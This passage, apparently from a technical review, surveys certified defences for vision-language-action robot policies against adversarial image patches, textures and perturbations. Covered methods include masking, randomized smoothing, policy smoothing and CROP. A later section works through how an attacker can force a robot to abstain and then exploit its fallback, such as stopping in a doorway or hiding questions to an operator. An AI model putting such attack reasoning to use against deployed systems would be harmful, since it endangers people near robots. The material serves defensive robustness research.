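The method sets τ to a percentile of the scores S from a separate set of unattacked runs. In the paper, α is the share of unattacked runs that may fail the check, not the failure probability α in CERTIFY. With 99 runs, τ is the 50th smallest score at α = 0.5 and the 90th smallest at α = 0.1. The smaller α lets more runs pass but also lets the actions differ more. The main results use α = 0.5.

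Theorem 1 of *CertVLA* states what a pass guarantees. If anchor i passes and mask j* hides the patch, then

d(A_ij* without the attack, A_i) ≤ τ · Q_ij*

again with the tiny constant added to Q_ij*. The actions that satisfy this inequality form the calibrated consistency region. The theorem holds for any patch content, including a patch designed with full knowledge of the defence. The certificate for a run requires every call to pass, and the patch may move between calls.

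The theorem guarantees that the action stays close to what the policy would do with two parts of the image hidden, but not that the robot completes its task. That masked action may be wrong if, for example, one of the masks hides the cup the robot is supposed to grasp. *CertVLA* therefore needs another condition for task success, dual-mask rollout correctness, which requires every run whose actions all stay within the consistency region to end in success. If this condition holds, a certified run must succeed. Experiments can make the condition plausible, but they can't establish it for every possible run.

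### CertVLA's results and cost

*CertVLA* tested four policies on LIBERO. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded under attack with the defence on, and the percentage that succeeded and also passed the check at every call.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Texture: success | Texture: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
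| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

On LIBERO's long tasks, textures reduced the two OpenVLA versions to 37% and 40% success even with the defence. On the physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 90% of runs without an attack. Under a patch attack, the defence raised its success from 40% to 60%, and 30% of the runs were certified successes. With ten trials, the improvement is two runs, which could easily be chance.

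*CertVLA* measures certified success by counting the runs that passed under the attacks tested, so the result is not a lower bound for other attacks. A different patch could make more anchors fail, and the robot would then carry out the best available action without a certificate. In image classification, by contrast, certified accuracy counts the clean images whose predicted label no permitted attack can change.

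The high certified rates are also hard to reconcile with α = 0.5. If τ is the median score of the calibration runs, only about half of new unattacked runs should pass, unless many scores are tied. Yet OpenVLA-OFT passed in at least 94% of runs under patch attack. The calibration runs may have been harder than the test runs, but the main text doesn't explain the high pass rate.

The main text of *CertVLA* gives no run times, but the algorithm determines how often the policy runs. With 25 masks, each decision takes 27 runs if the first anchor passes and at most 651 if none does. With the 64 masks used in some tests, the range is 66 to 4,161. Larger patches need larger masks or more of them, and both success and certified success fell as the permitted patch size grew.

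### Exact agreement for a list of commands

The check is much simpler for a robot with a command list, because two commands are either the same or different. It does not need the distance, the scales Q_ij or the limit τ. An anchor passes if every choice of second mask gives the same command. Researchers first developed patch certificates for discrete outputs like these, and *CertVLA* takes its masks from PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers.

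Exact agreement also allows a stronger guarantee, which a developer can check in advance on a clean image. Suppose the policy returns base-stop for every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If an attacker then adds a patch, the anchor whose mask hides it still passes with base-stop, because all its images are the same as before the attack. Any other anchor that passes must also give base-stop, because one of its second masks hides the patch. The robot therefore stops, whatever the patch looks like. With 25 masks, the check needs 325 different images, which would take roughly ten seconds at the speed Seferis and colleagues measured for LLaVA.

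This is masking, not randomized smoothing. It uses no noise, vote share or certified radius, and it has no sampling error if the policy always returns the same command for the same image. Smoothing limits how much a small change anywhere in the image can affect the vote. Masking removes a large change from one place, so its guarantee does not hold for a faint change to the whole image, which no mask can cover.

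Masking can fail dangerously when the command depends on something small. Suppose a distant person is small enough for one mask to cover, and the policy returns base-stop only because it sees the person. With the anchor that hides the person, the policy returns base-forward whichever second mask is added, so that anchor passes. Any anchor that leaves the person visible fails, because one of its second masks hides the person and changes the command to base-forward. The method therefore returns base-forward even without an attack, because it treats the person like a patch that makes the robot stop.

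A developer could avoid this by making the robot stop if any image with a single mask gives base-stop. An attacker could then cause needless stops, but could prevent a necessary stop only by placing the patch where every mask that hides it also hides the person. The rule needs only 25 runs and follows from the same covering argument, but none of these papers tests it.

### Smoothing over lighting and camera angle

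According to Seferis and colleagues, Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended smoothing for image classifiers to geometric transformations such as rotation. Their method adds noise to a number that describes the transformation, such as an angle, instead of to each pixel.

Brightness, the easiest example, is a semantic transformation, meaning that it changes how the scene looks but not its content. Suppose a lamp adds the same amount b to every pixel value. For each copy of the image, the robot draws one random number with standard deviation 0.1 and adds it to all the values. The lamp's shift and the random shift add up to a single shift, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies with b as the only input. If the lower bound on the vote share is 0.925, the command stays the same for any brightness change below 0.1 × 1.44, or 0.144. That is a change of size 56 in L2 distance, far larger than pixel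 noise could certify.

The guarantee covers only uniform brightness changes. A real lamp also casts shadows and makes some surfaces brighter than others. Camera values also can't exceed 1, so bright areas saturate and successive brightness shifts no longer add up exactly. Similarly, rotating an image by 5 degrees twice doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by 10 degrees, so a valid certificate has to allow for the difference. Sideways camera movement is harder still to cover, because near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden parts of the scene come into view. Rotating a flat image can't reproduce these effects.

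### Smoothing the image features

In most VLA policies, an encoder first turns the image into features, lists of numbers that the rest of the model uses. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models*, average these features over noisy copies instead of counting final answers. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For an image change of size ε, the similarity between the clean features and the smoothed features of the attacked image is at least

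2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

where S is (1 + s)/2, and s is the average similarity between the features of the clean image and those of its noisy copies. If s is 0.9, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.25, the similarity is at least 0.75.

This could suit policies with continuous actions, because it doesn't need a list of outputs. But the robot might choose a different action even if the features are similar. Xia and colleagues can turn the bound into a guarantee about the predicted class only for a simple classifier that compares the features with one reference vector per class. On ten ImageNet classes with σ = 0.5, they certified 83% of images against changes of size 0.5, compared with 77% for ordinary smoothing.

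Their denoiser and a second small network that adjusts the features also strengthened the guarantee. For the CLIP encoder, the average radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5 rose from 0.33 to 0.69 with these additions.

The researchers also attacked two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, but didn't test a robot policy. Under the strongest attack, smoothing raised LLaVA's accuracy in describing images from 1% to 65%. Smoothing with eight noisy copies per image added only about 0.28 seconds. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps, which can add up to an L2 size of 24 on a 224 by 224 image. That is far outside the certified radius, so the gain is an experimental result, not a certified one.

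### Several cameras

As with SPOC's two cameras, noise has to be added to every input an attacker might change, including readings such as joint positions. If the wrist camera's image gets no noise, an attacker who controls that image may be able to change the command freely.

When both cameras receive the same noise, a shared radius of 0.75 spread over two 224 by 224 images allows about a third of a brightness step per value, and an attacker who changes both images equally can use up to 0.53 on each. The developer can also give the cameras different noise levels. The command then stays the same as long as

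√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the sizes of the two changes and p is the lower bound on the vote share. With p = 0.925, σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.25, the radius is 0.72 if the attacker changes only the first image and 0.36 if the attacker changes only the second. This would let the developer keep more detail in the wrist camera's view of the gripper.

When a robot has two cameras, a sticker can appear at unrelated positions in the two views, so the defender has to mask both positions at once. With 25 masks per camera, there are 625 pairs to use as the first mask, and each needs testing with all 625 pairs as the second mask.

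Xu and colleagues suggest that a second view may make policies more robust, since the success rates of their two-camera policies fell less than OpenVLA's. They think training on more varied camera views could also explain part of the difference. OpenVLA-OFT still failed in about 65% of runs, so a second camera does not replace a defence. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier smoothing method, COMMIT, that certifies systems with several sensors against geometric transformations.

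### When the attacker controls the instruction

The certificate of Seferis and colleagues holds for one fixed instruction. If an attacker changes "stop at the door" to "go through the door", a policy that drives through the door is following its instruction correctly, so the robot needs a way to check who sent the instruction.

For smaller changes to the text, Seferis and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. The certificate would then cover a changed word only if its vector is close enough to the original word's vector. They leave adding noise to the characters and words themselves for future work.

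Delattre and colleagues handle attacks on the image and text together. They add Gaussian noise to the image and give each token in the exposed part of the text a probability β of being replaced by a random one. Their theorem gives the lowest vote share an attacker can cause by perturbing the image by ε and changing d tokens.

Separate certificates for the image and the text would not give this guarantee. Suppose base-stop has 80% of the votes at σ = 0.5. An image change of 0.4 can reduce its share to 52%, and a text change might reduce it to 60%. Each attack fails on its own, but together they could push base-stop below half.

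Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks whether an image and text are unsafe. They chose 400 examples in which the image and text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. With σ = 0.5, they certified 38% of them against an image change of 0.5 together with three added tokens. They also tested the method on census data, but not on robots. With 10,000 samples on one H100 GPU, certifying an example took about 500 seconds, compared with 156 for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees.

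These results don't apply to a robot that follows the majority vote. The smoothed LLaVA-Guard returns "unsafe" if the probability of that answer is above 0.000046, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. With this threshold and σ = 1, a vote share of one half gives an image radius of 3.9, while a majority vote would give a radius of zero. A low threshold makes sense for a filter that should rarely miss anything unsafe, but a robot that stopped whenever so few noisy copies called for it might rarely move.

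It is hard to certify a majority vote against even one changed word. The original and altered instructions produce the same noisy text only when the changed word is randomly replaced, which happens with probability β. The attacker can therefore lower the vote share by up to 1 − β. Delattre and colleagues mostly use β = 0.25, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 25%. Certifying a majority against one changed word would require β above one half, and the robot would then usually receive an instruction with most of its exposed words replaced at random.

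A short list of permitted instructions avoids that problem. The developer can run CERTIFY on the image once for each instruction and divide α among the runs. A small change to the image then can't alter the command for any instruction on the list, although an attacker who can send instructions can still choose which one the robot receives.

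## Extending the guarantee from one command to a whole task

Seferis and colleagues' method certifies one command for one image, but a robot that fetches a cup from another room may make 200 decisions. Each command moves the robot and so changes the next image. To guarantee anything about the whole task, the developer has to combine the certificates for individual commands or certify the outcome of the run directly.

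### Chaining certificates

Suppose an attacker can alter camera images on their way to the policy but can't touch anything else. The robot runs CERTIFY at every step, and the attacker's change is always smaller than the certified radius. At the first step, the smoothed policy returns the same command as it would for the clean image. The robot therefore moves as it would have without the attack, and its camera faces the same view at the second step. The same reasoning applies to the second step and every later one, so the whole run is the same as it would have been without an attack.

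The argument allows for chance events such as a slipping wheel, because the unattacked robot would have done the same things with the same slips. But the certificates have to come from the run itself, because radii from a recorded run apply only to the recorded images, and a second trip down the same corridor produces slightly different ones. If the policy also uses earlier images, the radius has to cover the combined change to all the images, so a change of 0.2 to each of four images counts as a change of 0.4.

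If CERTIFY abstains on even one command, the guarantee no longer covers the whole task. Suppose the votes at a junction are split between left and right, so CERTIFY abstains, and the attacker steers the robot left, into the wrong corridor. The remaining 150 commands may all have valid certificates, but these show only that the attacker can't change what the robot does in that corridor.

Physical changes invalidate the argument in other ways. A sticker on a wall covers more of the image as the robot approaches, so the L2 size of the change grows in inverse proportion to the distance. A sticker that changes the image by 0.3 at five metres changes it by about 1.5 at one metre. The argument also assumes that the world responds to each command as it would have without the attacker. If the attacker moves a chair into the robot's path, the robot may return the same command as before and hit the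 chair.

### Errors over 200 decisions

With a failure probability α of 0.001 per decision, the chance of at least one false certificate in 200 decisions is at most 20%, by the union bound. If the errors are independent, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To keep the union bound at 5%, the developer has to set α to 0.05/200, or 0.00025.

This correction reduces the radius only slightly. At σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 0.75 to 0.70 for 100 unanimous votes and from 1.23 to 1.20 for 1,000.

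Abstentions are a much bigger problem. If 95% of decisions are certifiable and the failures are independent, the chance that all 200 are certifiable is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. The table shows the share of runs in which every decision was certified.

| Decisions that are certifiable | Runs of 10 decisions | Runs of 50 | Runs of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
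| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Certification failures are unlikely to be independent. If they all occurred in the same few runs, most runs could be certified from start to finish. However, a robot that switches commands has to pass close to a tie between them, so nearly every useful run contains some decisions that are hard to certify. Chaining certificates looks more realistic for a planner that picks ten subtasks than for a policy that steers every 20 cm.

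### Policy smoothing

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids the problem by certifying the agent's average total reward over the run while letting individual commands change.

At each step, the agent adds Gaussian noise to its observation once, runs the policy once and carries out the result. It takes no vote, so it never abstains and is about as fast as the original policy. The attacker has a budget B for the whole run:

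√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² ) ≤ B

Here δ_t is the change to the observation at step t. The attacker can use the entire budget on one important image or spread it across several. The attacker can also adapt each change to everything the agent has seen and done so far.

The theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome of the run, such as "the robot delivers the cup". If the outcome has probability at least p without an attack, then under any attack within the budget its probability is at least

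Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

This is the half-space formula for a single image, except that the outcome of the run replaces the command and the total budget replaces the change to one image. Suppose a robot succeeds in 950 of 1,000 noisy runs at σ = 0.5. The lower bound on its success rate is 0.925, as in the earlier voting example. The guaranteed success rate is Φ(1.44 − 0.5), or 83%, for a budget of 0.25, 67% for a budget of 0.5, and 29% for a budget of 1.

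These budgets are small for a long run. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.5 evenly over 200 images can change each by only 0.035. With chaining, the guarantee would hold for changes up to the certified radius in every image. If that radius is 0.36, the changes can reach a total L2 size of 5.1 over the run, far more than policy smoothing can cover. But policy smoothing still gives a guarantee when the attacker uses the whole budget on the one image where the robot is undecided.

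### Why adapting doesn't defeat the bound

Joining the 200 images into one long input is not enough to apply the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, because the attacker can adapt during the run. If the noise at step one makes the robot turn left, the attacker can respond with a different change at step two. Later changes then depend on earlier noise, so the attacked sequence no longer follows the shifted Gaussian distribution that the original proof requires.

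Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in three stages. In the first, they show that the attacker gains nothing by choosing at random, because at least one of the choices is at least as bad for the agent as the average. In the second, they let the attacker use any leftover budget at the last step, which can only weaken the bound.

The last stage of the proof works backwards from the end of the run. Once everything before the last two changes is fixed, those two changes amount to shifting a Gaussian distribution, and only the length of the shift matters. The proof can therefore replace both with a single change of the same combined size at the earlier step. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first step, before there is any noise to react to, and the standard half-space argument then gives the formula.

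The bound is also tight. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the agent gets its reward only if the first observed value is below a threshold. Shifting that value by B lowers the chance of reward by exactly the amount in the formula. Proving a higher guarantee would require knowing more about the task than the success rate.

When a reward has many possible values, applying the formula to the chance of exceeding each value and combining the results gives a bound on the average reward.

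### Results, and the failure on long games

Kumar and colleagues tested four simulated tasks, computing each certificate from 10,000 noisy runs at 95% confidence. Two of the tasks were Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, and a short version of the video game Pong that ends after one point, or about 100 steps. In both, the average score guaranteed under any attack within the budget was higher than the score an undefended agent achieved under the researchers' own attack.

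The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues don't know whether this is because the bound is pessimistic or because their attack was weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player reaches 21 points. The bound allows for a task in which one early change ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each point has little effect on the next. To lower the average score, an attacker has to interfere with many points, which takes a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points attacked. The noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow with the length of the game, so the certificate becomes useless. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would have the same problem, so it would be better to certify each delivery separately, with a new budget each time.

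### Why a voting robot can't use the same formula

The formula applies to a robot that acts on a single noisy copy at each step. If the robot votes over 100 copies, the attacker's change shifts all 100, and the combined shift is √100, or ten, times as large. A developer who measures success with the voting robot must therefore replace B with 10B in the formula. With a budget of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, the guaranteed success rate would then be practically zero.

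Acting on one noisy copy is a serious disadvantage for a VLA policy. Suppose that at each decision, the base policy wrongly returns gripper-open on one noisy copy in 1,000. Voting over many copies would filter out these errors, but a robot that acts on a single copy for each of 200 decisions would wrongly open its gripper at least once in about 18% of runs.

The policy also has to complete the task with noise on every image. In the sensor-noise test by Yan and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded in about 52% of runs at a noise level of roughly 0.12. If that were the true success rate under smoothing, the guaranteed success rate for a budget of 0.12 would be only 17%.

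Certification also takes many complete runs. At five minutes each, 10,000 runs would take a physical robot about 35 days. A simulator is faster, but the guarantee then applies to the simulated robot.

### CROP and the search over possible runs

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers guarantees for both actions and rewards. Its agents score each action by its estimated future reward. CROP averages these scores over noisy copies of the observation and picks the action with the highest average. The certified radius has the same form as the runner-up formula for votes, with the scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

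The chaining argument applies to deterministic environments, where the same action always has the same effect. If the attack on every image is smaller than the smallest radius in the run, which belongs to the least certain decision, no action in the run changes.

For larger attacks, CROP works out which actions the attacker could cause in each state. As the attack size increases, these include only the best action at first, then also the second best, and so on. CROP follows every possible branch to the end of the run and takes the lowest total reward, which is a valid lower bound even if some actions change.

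This search is hard to apply to a physical robot. If an attacker can choose between two commands at ten points in a run, there may be 1,024 branches, and with 30 such points there may be more than a billion. Wu and colleagues reduce the number by discarding branches that can't affect the result and reusing earlier results, but they still need a simulator that can return to any earlier state. A real robot can't turn left and then return to exactly the same state to try turning right.

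CROP's other reward bounds come from runs with noise at every step, much as in policy smoothing. The attacker may change each of H images by up to ε, for a total of ε√H. The median reward under attack is then at least as high as this percentile of the rewards without an attack:

Φ( −ε√H / σ )

For 200 steps at σ = 0.5, a limit of 0.01 per image gives the 39th percentile, while a limit of 0.1 per image gives the 0.2nd percentile, which is close to the worst run.

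Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods, and the results depended heavily on the game. Agents in Freeway tolerated noise levels up to 1.0. In Pong, suitable levels were only 0.01 to 0.03, and the search gave useful reward bounds only for small attacks. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell regularly during play. A robot's certified radius could vary in a similar way, from large in empty corridors to small at doors.

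### Work since 2021

These were early results on video games and simple control tasks. Later work improved the calculations and the training, but the policy-smoothing theorem remained in use.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average reward directly. It calculates a limit on how far an attack can shift the probabilities of different runs, then uses convex optimisation to find the lowest average reward within that limit. It uses 1,000 noisy runs to set up the calculation and another 10,000 to compute the bound with 99% confidence. On Cartpole and Freeway, its bounds were higher than those of Kumar and colleagues, but the difference shrank as the noise increased.

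When a robot's task is scored only as success or failure, the formula of Kumar and colleagues is already tight, so a better bound has to come from a smaller allowance for sampling error or from more knowledge of the task.

Mu and colleagues also say that CROP can't handle an attacker who adapts. This objection applies to CROP's proof for noisy runs, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile formula for adaptive attackers, with B = ε√H. CROP's certificates for single actions are unaffected because they hold for every change within the radius, however the attacker chose it.

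ReCePS can also certify against an attacker who replaces a limited number of actions. To get this guarantee, the agent deliberately takes the worst action with some probability, both in training and in operation. That may be acceptable in Cartpole, but a service robot shouldn't do it.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) keeps the policy-smoothing certificate but changes the training. Its training method, CAMP, penalises the agent when the scores of its two best actions are too close. This penalty can make the agent overestimate future rewards, so a second network learns the task in the ordinary way, and the agent learns to imitate that network's choices.

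In one version of Cartpole at σ = 0.4, CAMP guaranteed twice as much reward as ordinary training on noisy observations for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains in Atari games were smaller. Training with CAMP usually took about twice as long, for example 30 GPU hours instead of 15 for Freeway. CAMP also needs a score for each action, which many VLA policies don't produce. A developer might be able to use the command probabilities instead, but nobody has tested this in the work described here.

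Chaining has also returned for VLA policies, since *CertVLA* certifies a run only if every call to the policy passes its masking check.

### Choosing a guarantee for a service robot

| Guarantee | How the robot acts | Limit on the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command stays the same | vote at every step | for each image | one abstention ends it |
| The attack never causes a forbidden command | vote at every step | for each image | the robot may stop needlessly |
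| The success rate stays above a bound | one noisy copy per step | for the whole run | some runs may still be dangerous |

Most tasks don't need every command to stay the same. If an attacker makes the robot turn six degrees too far and the robot corrects itself at the next step, the error does no harm, but the complete certificate would still fail.

A bound on the success rate covers what the owner wants from the robot, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A robot that succeeds in 90% of runs might leave the cup in the kitchen in the other 10%, or it might drive into someone. The developer can use the same formula to certify "no collision" as a separate outcome. Even so, if the lower bound on the chance of a collision-free run is 99.3% without an attack, an attack with B = σ could reduce that chance to about 93%.

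For dangerous commands, a guarantee at each decision is probably the better choice. If a command is forbidden whatever the camera shows, the developer doesn't need smoothing. For example, a controller can block gripper-open for as long as the robot is carrying hot tea. Smoothing helps when the robot needs the camera image to tell whether a command is dangerous, as with driving forward when a person may be in the way.

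Suppose the robot drives forward only if CERTIFY returns base-forward with a radius of at least 0.25, and otherwise stops. Then no image change smaller than 0.25 can turn base-stop into base-forward, except when sampling error makes a certificate false. Unlike the chaining argument, this guarantee doesn't depend on how the robot got to its current position, so it holds even if the attacker has already sent the robot down the wrong corridor. The guarantee still needs the same correction for 200 decisions, and it can't help if the policy would drive into the person on a clean image.

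### What the robot does when it abstains

The developer has to choose in advance what the robot does after an abstention, because an attacker may be able to trigger it.

The obvious choice is to stop. In a static scene, the robot can pause, draw fresh noise and try again from the same position. If it eventually gets a certificate, only the timing of its movements has changed, so the chaining argument still holds. But each attempt is another statistical test and adds to the total chance of error. With up to three attempts for each of 200 decisions, keeping that total to 5% requires α to be about 0.00008 per test. If the votes are almost tied, more attempts may never produce a certificate.

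Stopping can be dangerous when things around the robot keep moving. Suppose the robot crosses a three-metre aisle used by forklifts, moving 20 cm per command, so it makes 15 decisions on the way. If each decision has an independent 5% chance of abstention, the robot has a 54% chance of stopping at least once in the aisle. It would be safer to require a certificate before the robot enters. If the robot abstains once inside, a simple controller could take over and drive it straight to the other side, braking only if a distance sensor detects an obstacle.

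Repeating the last command when CERTIFY abstains keeps the robot moving, but tends to fail when changing commands matters most. CERTIFY is likely to abstain just as the robot should switch from base-forward to base-stop for a person, and repeating the last command would then keep it driving forward. Repeating is reasonable if the last command was base-stop, or if it finishes a short movement that another sensor has checked.

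A person can resolve unusual cases if the robot can wait safely for an answer. But if the robot asks for help on 5% of 200 decisions, the person gets ten questions per run. Someone supervising several robots may start approving requests without looking. The person also needs a view of the scene that doesn't rely only on the image the attacker may have changed.

A simpler controller is the best option when the robot can't wait, as long as it doesn't depend on the same camera. If an attacker can fool the simpler controller with an altered image, they can get around the certificate by forcing the policy to abstain.

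If no action passes its check, *CertVLA* lets the robot carry out the best candidate, but the run loses its certificate. On LIBERO's spatial tasks under patch attack, π0 completed 82% of runs: 36% with a certificate for every call and 46% with at least one uncertified action. If the robot had stopped for good at the first failed check, it would have completed none of the runs with uncertified actions. The results don't show whether any of those actions would have been dangerous near people.

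### Forcing the robot to abstain

An attacker may not need to change the command, because a much smaller change to the image can cause an abstention. Suppose base-forward has a true vote share of 95% at σ = 0.5. The attacker has to change the image by at least 0.82 to give another command the majority.

Suppose the robot takes 100 votes and drives forward only if the certified radius is at least 0.25. It needs 84 votes for base-forward. In the worst case, an image change of about 0.34 lowers the true share to 83.5%, and the robot abstains about half the time. With 1,000 votes, the attacker would need a change of about 0.51, but at the speed measured for LLaVA each vote would take 38 seconds. Even with unlimited votes, a change of 0.57 would be enough, because the robot still requires a certified radius of at least 0.25.

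The fallback determines what the attacker gains. If the robot stops, the attacker can make it block a doorway or hold it in a forklift aisle. If it repeats its last command, the attacker can wait until it is driving forward and then keep it going. If it asks a person, the attacker can trigger a stream of questions and hide the important one among them.

A developer can limit the damage by choosing the fallback based on where the robot is and what it is carrying, and by capping how often the robot can repeat a command. The system should also alert the operator to a burst of abstentions in a place where the policy doesn't normally abstain. An attacker can still force abstentions despite these measures, so the fallback has to be safe whenever an attacker might trigger it.

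## Evaluating and reporting a certified robot policy

A policy that returned base-forward for every image would get perfect robustness scores, even though it would drive the robot into anyone in its path. Its true vote share would be 1, so its certified radius would be unlimited. With only 1,000 samples at σ = 0.5, CERTIFY would return a radius of 1.23 for every image and never abstain.

### Stable commands and correct commands

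A certificate can look the same for driving forward in an empty corridor, which is safe, and driving forward when a person is standing there, which is dangerous. Speed and cargo also affect safety. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a service robot can avoid every collision and still move too fast through a crowd, turn sharply while carrying something fragile, or block a wheelchair user's path.

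A certified radius can be too large. Suppose a thin cable lies on the floor in front of a robot. In the camera image, the cable is 40 pixels long and one pixel wide, and each of its 120 colour values differs from the floor's by 0.05. The ℓ2 distance between the images with and without the cable is 0.05 × √120, or about 0.55. If the policy outputs "forward" on the image without the cable, with a certified radius of 0.6, it must also output "forward" on the image with the cable, and the robot will drive over it.

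The path-finding study shows how misleading the radius can be as a score. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* compares five ways of training the same small network:

| Training | Average certified radius | Success without attack | Success under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.088 | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Radius penalty on recordings | 0.183 | 59.2% | 8.3% |
| Attack training, then radius penalty on recordings | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |
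| Attack training | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Attack training, then radius penalty on the policy's own runs | 0.141 | 95.0% | 77.5% |

The two policies with the largest radii had by far the lowest success rates without an attack. This comparison isn't exact, because the radii are for the smoothed policies and the success rates are for the unsmoothed ones. The study's term for its measure, "certified action stability", is a good one because the measure doesn't depend on whether the action was right.

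### Deciding which commands are right

Certified accuracy counts only correct answers. When Seferis and colleagues measured it, the correct answer was always a refusal, but a robot developer needs a reference command for each camera frame. That command can come from a person or from a planner that is given the location of everything in the scene.

Scoring a policy against one reference command per frame is often too strict. A robot can pass a table on the left or the right, and if the expert went left, a policy that goes right would count as wrong. A better label lists all the acceptable commands for the frame and, separately, the dangerous ones. If a person is directly ahead, base-stop and base-backward may both be acceptable, arm-raise may be useless but harmless, and base-forward is dangerous.

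Several acceptable commands can also split the vote. Suppose 450 of 1,000 copies vote for left, 400 for right and 150 for forward, which would hit the table. CERTIFY abstains, although 85% of the votes are for acceptable commands. The papers don't give a formula for this case, but one follows from the half-space bound. Let g be the lower bound on the combined share of k acceptable commands. At least one of them has a k-th of that share, and no other command can have more than the votes outside the group. An acceptable command therefore wins as long as the group keeps more than k/(k + 1) of the votes, which gives

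R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(g) − Φ⁻¹(k/(k + 1)) )

With one acceptable command, this is the usual radius. In the example, g is about 0.812 and k is 2, so the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.23. No smaller change can make the smoothed policy output forward. In operation, PREDICT would often abstain because left and right are nearly tied. An attacker might also make the robot alternate between left and right without getting past the table, even though each command is acceptable on its own.

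### The figures a report should give

| Figure | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | at several stated radii, separately for each correct command |
| Abstention rate | for CERTIFY and for PREDICT, and near changes of command |
| Task success without attack | for the smoothed policy and the base policy |
| Forbidden-command bound | share of frames where no change below a stated size can produce a dangerous command |
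| Failure probability | per decision and per episode, meaning one complete run |
| Noise level and image resolution | pixel scale, and whether noise enters before or after resizing |
| Time per decision | number of samples, hardware, and the slowest decisions as well as the average |

Certified accuracy should count abstentions as failures. Suppose CERTIFY returns an acceptable command on 400 of 500 frames, an unacceptable one on 40, and abstains on 60. The certified accuracy at radius zero is 80%. Leaving out the abstentions would raise it to 91%, and a policy could then score higher by abstaining on difficult frames. The report should list the 40 certified mistakes separately, especially if any are dangerous.

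Certified accuracy averaged over all frames can hide failures on the frames that matter most. Suppose a test set has 900 frames of empty corridor and 100 with a person in the way. A policy that always drives forward has a certified accuracy of 90% at any radius up to 1.23. A useful policy might reach 75% on the empty frames and 40% on the frames with a person at a radius of 0.5, for a lower overall score of 71.5%. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each correct command shows that the always-forward policy scores zero on the frames where it should stop.

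Average radius has a similar problem. A policy with a radius of 0.3 on every frame has the same average as one with 1.2 on a quarter of frames and zero on the rest. At a required radius of 0.25, the first is certified on every frame and the second on only a quarter.

A report needs to state the scale of the noise level because some vision models divide pixel values by about 0.23 before processing them. If a developer adds noise with σ = 0.5 after that step, the noise level is about 0.11 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. A reader who assumed the usual scale would think the certified radius was more than four times as large as it is.

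Task success without an attack shows how much smoothing reduces the robot's performance. Li and colleagues list other measures suited to robots, such as the share of runs with at least one safety violation. They note that such measures should be reported with a success rate, since a robot that refuses every task is safe but completes none of them. The report should also state which fallback the robot used when PREDICT abstained, because a robot that calls a person for help may complete many tasks that it couldn't complete alone.

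*CertVLA* reports task success and certified success separately, which is good practice, but its ten runs on a physical robot are too few for a precise result. Its six successes give a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 88%, and its three certified successes give one from 7% to 65%. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the interval for task success would narrow to about 50% to 70%. Frames from the same run resemble one another, so 500 frames from ten runs provide much less evidence than 500 frames from 100 runs. Confidence intervals for certified accuracy should therefore treat each run as one unit.

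### Published evidence on VLA policies

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a smoothing certificate for a VLA policy that picks from a fixed command list, though it is hard to be sure in such a fast-moving field. Recent papers describe the same gap. In April 2026, Li and colleagues called certified radii for VLA policies an open challenge. In August, *CertVLA* described the certifiable robustness of VLA policies to physical attacks as largely unexplored, and its certificate doesn't use smoothing.

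The closest measurement is probably the path-finding study, which certified actions on 1,500 states from the policies' own runs, but its agents have no camera and receive no written instructions. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a vision-language model that answers questions about medical images. It extracts the final answer from the model's text and certifies the most common one. A robot's commands could be certified in much the same way, but the SafeMed-R1 model does not control a robot.

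Two surveys argue that certificates for single images aren't enough. Li and colleagues write that a certificate for a VLA policy must cover the whole trajectory because small errors at each step compound. They expect progress to come from combining bounds on each step with a guarantee that the trajectory stays stable. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) likewise warns that tiny changes at each step can cause a large drift over a long run, which a bound on single images can't capture.

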